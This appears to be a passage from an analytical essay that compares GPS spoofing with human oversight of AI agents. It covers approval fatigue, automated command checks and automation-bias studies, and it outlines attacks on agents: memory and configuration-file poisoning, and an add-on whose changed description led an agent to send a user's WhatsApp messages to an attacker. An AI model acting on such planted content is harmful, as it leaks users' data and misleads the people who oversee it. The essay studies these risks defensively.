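Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the drop may be due to which testers got that far. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

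Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, or about 15%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, presumably the ones that looked harmless.

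Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and several of its comparisons favour the new setting. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The testers' result is harder to dismiss because the gap is so large and the commands were identical.

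A terrain warning such as "pull up" signals danger, so false warnings gradually make it less meaningful. Approval requests don't signal danger, and most appear only because the software asks by default. Developers can therefore remove the routine ones, while an airline can't simply remove terrain warnings. But people then depend on the automated check, which an adversary can study and attack. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic brought in to attack the check, helped reduce its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

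### False information can outlast the attack

Some GPS receivers keep false orbit data after the spoofing stops, which may affect the next crew. AI agents can keep false information similarly, because many save notes, settings and files for later sessions. According to SmarterArticles, attackers have begun planting configuration files that agents load and trust each time they start. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams attacked AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, one of which was poisoning the agents' memory.

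A user's approval can also stay in effect after the conditions in which they gave it have changed. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an add-on that looked harmless at first and later changed its description. The new description made an agent send a user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker through a messaging tool the user had already approved.

This evidence shows that contamination can persist, but not how often it does. Researchers carried out the demonstrations, and the large competition gave each attacker only one turn, so it did not measure persistence.

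An AI agent is in some ways easier to restore after an attack than a navigation receiver. People can read the agent's stored notes and, if they keep dated copies, restore one from before the attack. But they need to know when the attack began, and often nobody noticed. Erasing all the notes is safer, but it destroys useful work and doesn't correct false conclusions already copied into reports or passed to other agents. Starting each sensitive task without any stored memory would be the equivalent of resetting a receiver between flights.

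### Fallback needs people who can still do the task

A ship's officer who never plots a position by radar will struggle when GPS fails. The AI equivalent is an analyst or programmer who has to take over a task that a model normally does. The most direct evidence of fading skill comes from medicine and involves no adversary. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that when doctors at four Polish clinics worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

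An experiment on national security supports a related point, that people who are better at a task rely less on advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

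Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The 16% estimate is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

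Changing an answer to follow the advice was sensible for many participants, since much of the advice was right. The average participant got just over half of the practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing between two options. The experiment therefore supports keeping people competent at the task, but it does not show that relying on AI made anyone less competent.

The analogy also weakens when AI does work its overseers could never do. An officer who loses GPS returns to a method navigators used for generations, but a team that asks a model to read 50,000 intercepted messages overnight may have no manual method that is fast enough. The team's realistic fallback is a narrower task, such as reading the 50 messages that matter most to the decision.

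### People must be able to act before they know the cause

An officer who doubts the ship's position can slow down or head for open water without knowing who is transmitting. People who oversee AI systems also need to be able to act on a doubt before they know its cause, and developers have begun to make this possible. OpenAI monitors its use of GPT-6 Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour, and its internal system alerts staff who can stop the work. The company also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, and restarted one large training run on 28 August 2026 once new safety and security requirements were in place.

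These measures show that the company can interrupt expensive work. But the pause was over security requirements, not a suspected false input, and the published material doesn't show how quickly staff respond to an alert. In New Mexico, the jamming stopped six minutes after it was requested to stop, even though everyone involved knew its source.

Stopping is usually easier for an AI agent than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying. A programmer can leave an agent idle for an hour with little harm. However, an agent may send a message or delete a database before anyone reads the alert, so people need to be able to stop it before it does something irreversible. Claude Code's automated check can block an action before it runs, and it returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to make the difficult decisions with little recent practice at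 reviewing commands.

An adversary may also want the system to stop. If an obviously planted instruction can make a military headquarters shut down its analysis software, the attacker has achieved something like jamming. Operators need a way to isolate the suspect source and keep working with the others.

### Military decision support

Armed forces have strong reasons to use AI for tasks in which an adversary will try to deceive them. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US commanders used it extensively in the 2026 war with Iran and got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier use, a team of 20 matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A team of 20 can't redo the work of 2,000 people by hand, so it depends more on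 the software and on whatever independent sources it still has.

The study of West Point cadets is somewhat reassuring. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

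Kahn and colleagues say the cadets' training may be the cause, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

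A second finding, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, probably does not measure distrust. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. They also seem to have counted all the easier rounds with AI advice, since the 702 members of the public had ten rounds each, half of them easier and four-ninths with AI advice:

702 × 10 × 1/2 × 4/9 = 1,560

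which is close to the 1,592 trials in the published calculation. If so, a participant who was already right, and received advice that agreed, would count as having rejected it.

In real accidents, crews have both trusted automation that was wrong and rejected automation that was right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automated identification, and three people died in total. Kahn and colleagues write that the Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew rejected the result. Training people to trust AI less would therefore be dangerous too. None of these accidents involved falsified inputs, and the experiments did not include an adversary, so we still have no test of how trained officers behave when someone has deliberately corrupted their AI system.

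### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has written several of these lessons into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally verify each match separately.

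These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that some other high-risk rules will not apply until 2028. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover Maven.

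Article 14 deals well with the power to act, since nobody has to identify an attacker before using the stop button. It is less specific about the conditions that make oversight work. If two people check the same image against the same corrupted database, their agreement adds little because they share an input. The article also doesn't limit how many decisions one person may have to review. A company could argue that a human is in control even if staff press the approval button almost every time. A regulator could reply that this is not effective oversight, and the data on approval fatigue would support that reply.

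### An analyst and a frigate that never sailed

Suppose someone fakes a foreign frigate's AIS broadcasts, as happened to HMS Defender in 2021, so that the ship appears to leave port overnight and pass two miles off a disputed coast. The frigate is still in port. A naval analyst's morning AI summary of ship movements lists the voyage as high-confidence and cites two ship-tracking companies and a news site. The summary describes its sources accurately and contains no planted instruction, so a filter for prompt injection finds nothing wrong.

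How much the analyst should believe depends on whether the three sources are independent. Suppose the odds that the frigate would sail that night were 1 to 100, and that each report is 20 times as likely if it really sailed. These numbers are invented for illustration. For three independent reports, the odds become

1/100 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 80

or about 99% in favour of the voyage. But if all three reports come from the same AIS broadcasts, they count only once:

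1/100 × 20 = 0.2

which is about 17%. The model's high confidence may come entirely from counting one broadcast three times.

The analyst then obtains a satellite image showing a ship of the right size at the frigate's berth. Suppose such an image is 50 times more likely if the frigate stayed in port than if it had sailed. An analyst who recognised that the reports shared a source would now put the chance of a voyage at about 0.4%. One who counted the reports separately would still put it at about 62% and might dismiss the image as showing a different ship, so overlooking a shared source can do harm even after good evidence arrives.

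Old contamination could have a similar effect. If false tracks from earlier weeks had left a note in the system's memory that the frigate often patrols there, the starting odds might be closer to 1 to 4. A single false broadcast would then make the voyage seem about 83% likely.

It is enough for the analyst to mark the movement as unconfirmed, tell commanders that all the reports depend on AIS, and ask for radar data or an image, even without knowing who forged the broadcasts. This requires an analyst who still knows how to read the raw tracks and where tracking companies get their data. It also takes time, and an analyst who has already seen 59 good summaries that day may well approve the sixtieth without checking.

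### When there is no true position to measure

The analyst could settle where the frigate was because a ship is in only one place at a time and satellite images can show it without relying on AIS. If the summary had added that the voyage showed a new willingness to fight over the coast, the analyst would have had no instrument to measure that. The same is true of many judgements people ask AI to help with, such as which applicant would make the best manager or whether a government is bluffing.

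This is a serious objection to carrying lessons over from navigation. It most weakens the advice to find a second source, because two independent experts may disagree about a government's intentions even if neither has been deceived. It also makes calibrated trust harder to define, because people can match their reliance on a system to its reliability only if someone can find out how often it is right.

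The objection has less force where a judgement rests on facts that someone can check. If the frigate never left port, its reported voyage can't be evidence of anything. An analyst can also test sources the way receivers find a faulty satellite, by leaving out each one in turn and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If the conclusion depends on a single report, that report deserves a closer look. As in a receiver, the method fails when all the sources are false and agree with each other.

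The other lessons depend less on whether the truth can be measured. Reviewers get tired whatever they are reviewing, and a false note in an agent's memory persists whether it concerns a ship's position or a minister's motives. Even a measurable truth does not help people who do not check it. The officers of the Royal Majesty ran the ship aground even though a second navigation system on board showed the correct position.

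The lack of a measurable truth is a greater problem for researchers. They can time a crew's response because they know when the false position began, and the competition's software could usually check whether an agent had taken the forbidden action. If an adversary used planted reports to shift an intelligence assessment from "unlikely" to "possible", researchers would have no such moment or action to record, and so no obvious way to count the analysts who missed it.
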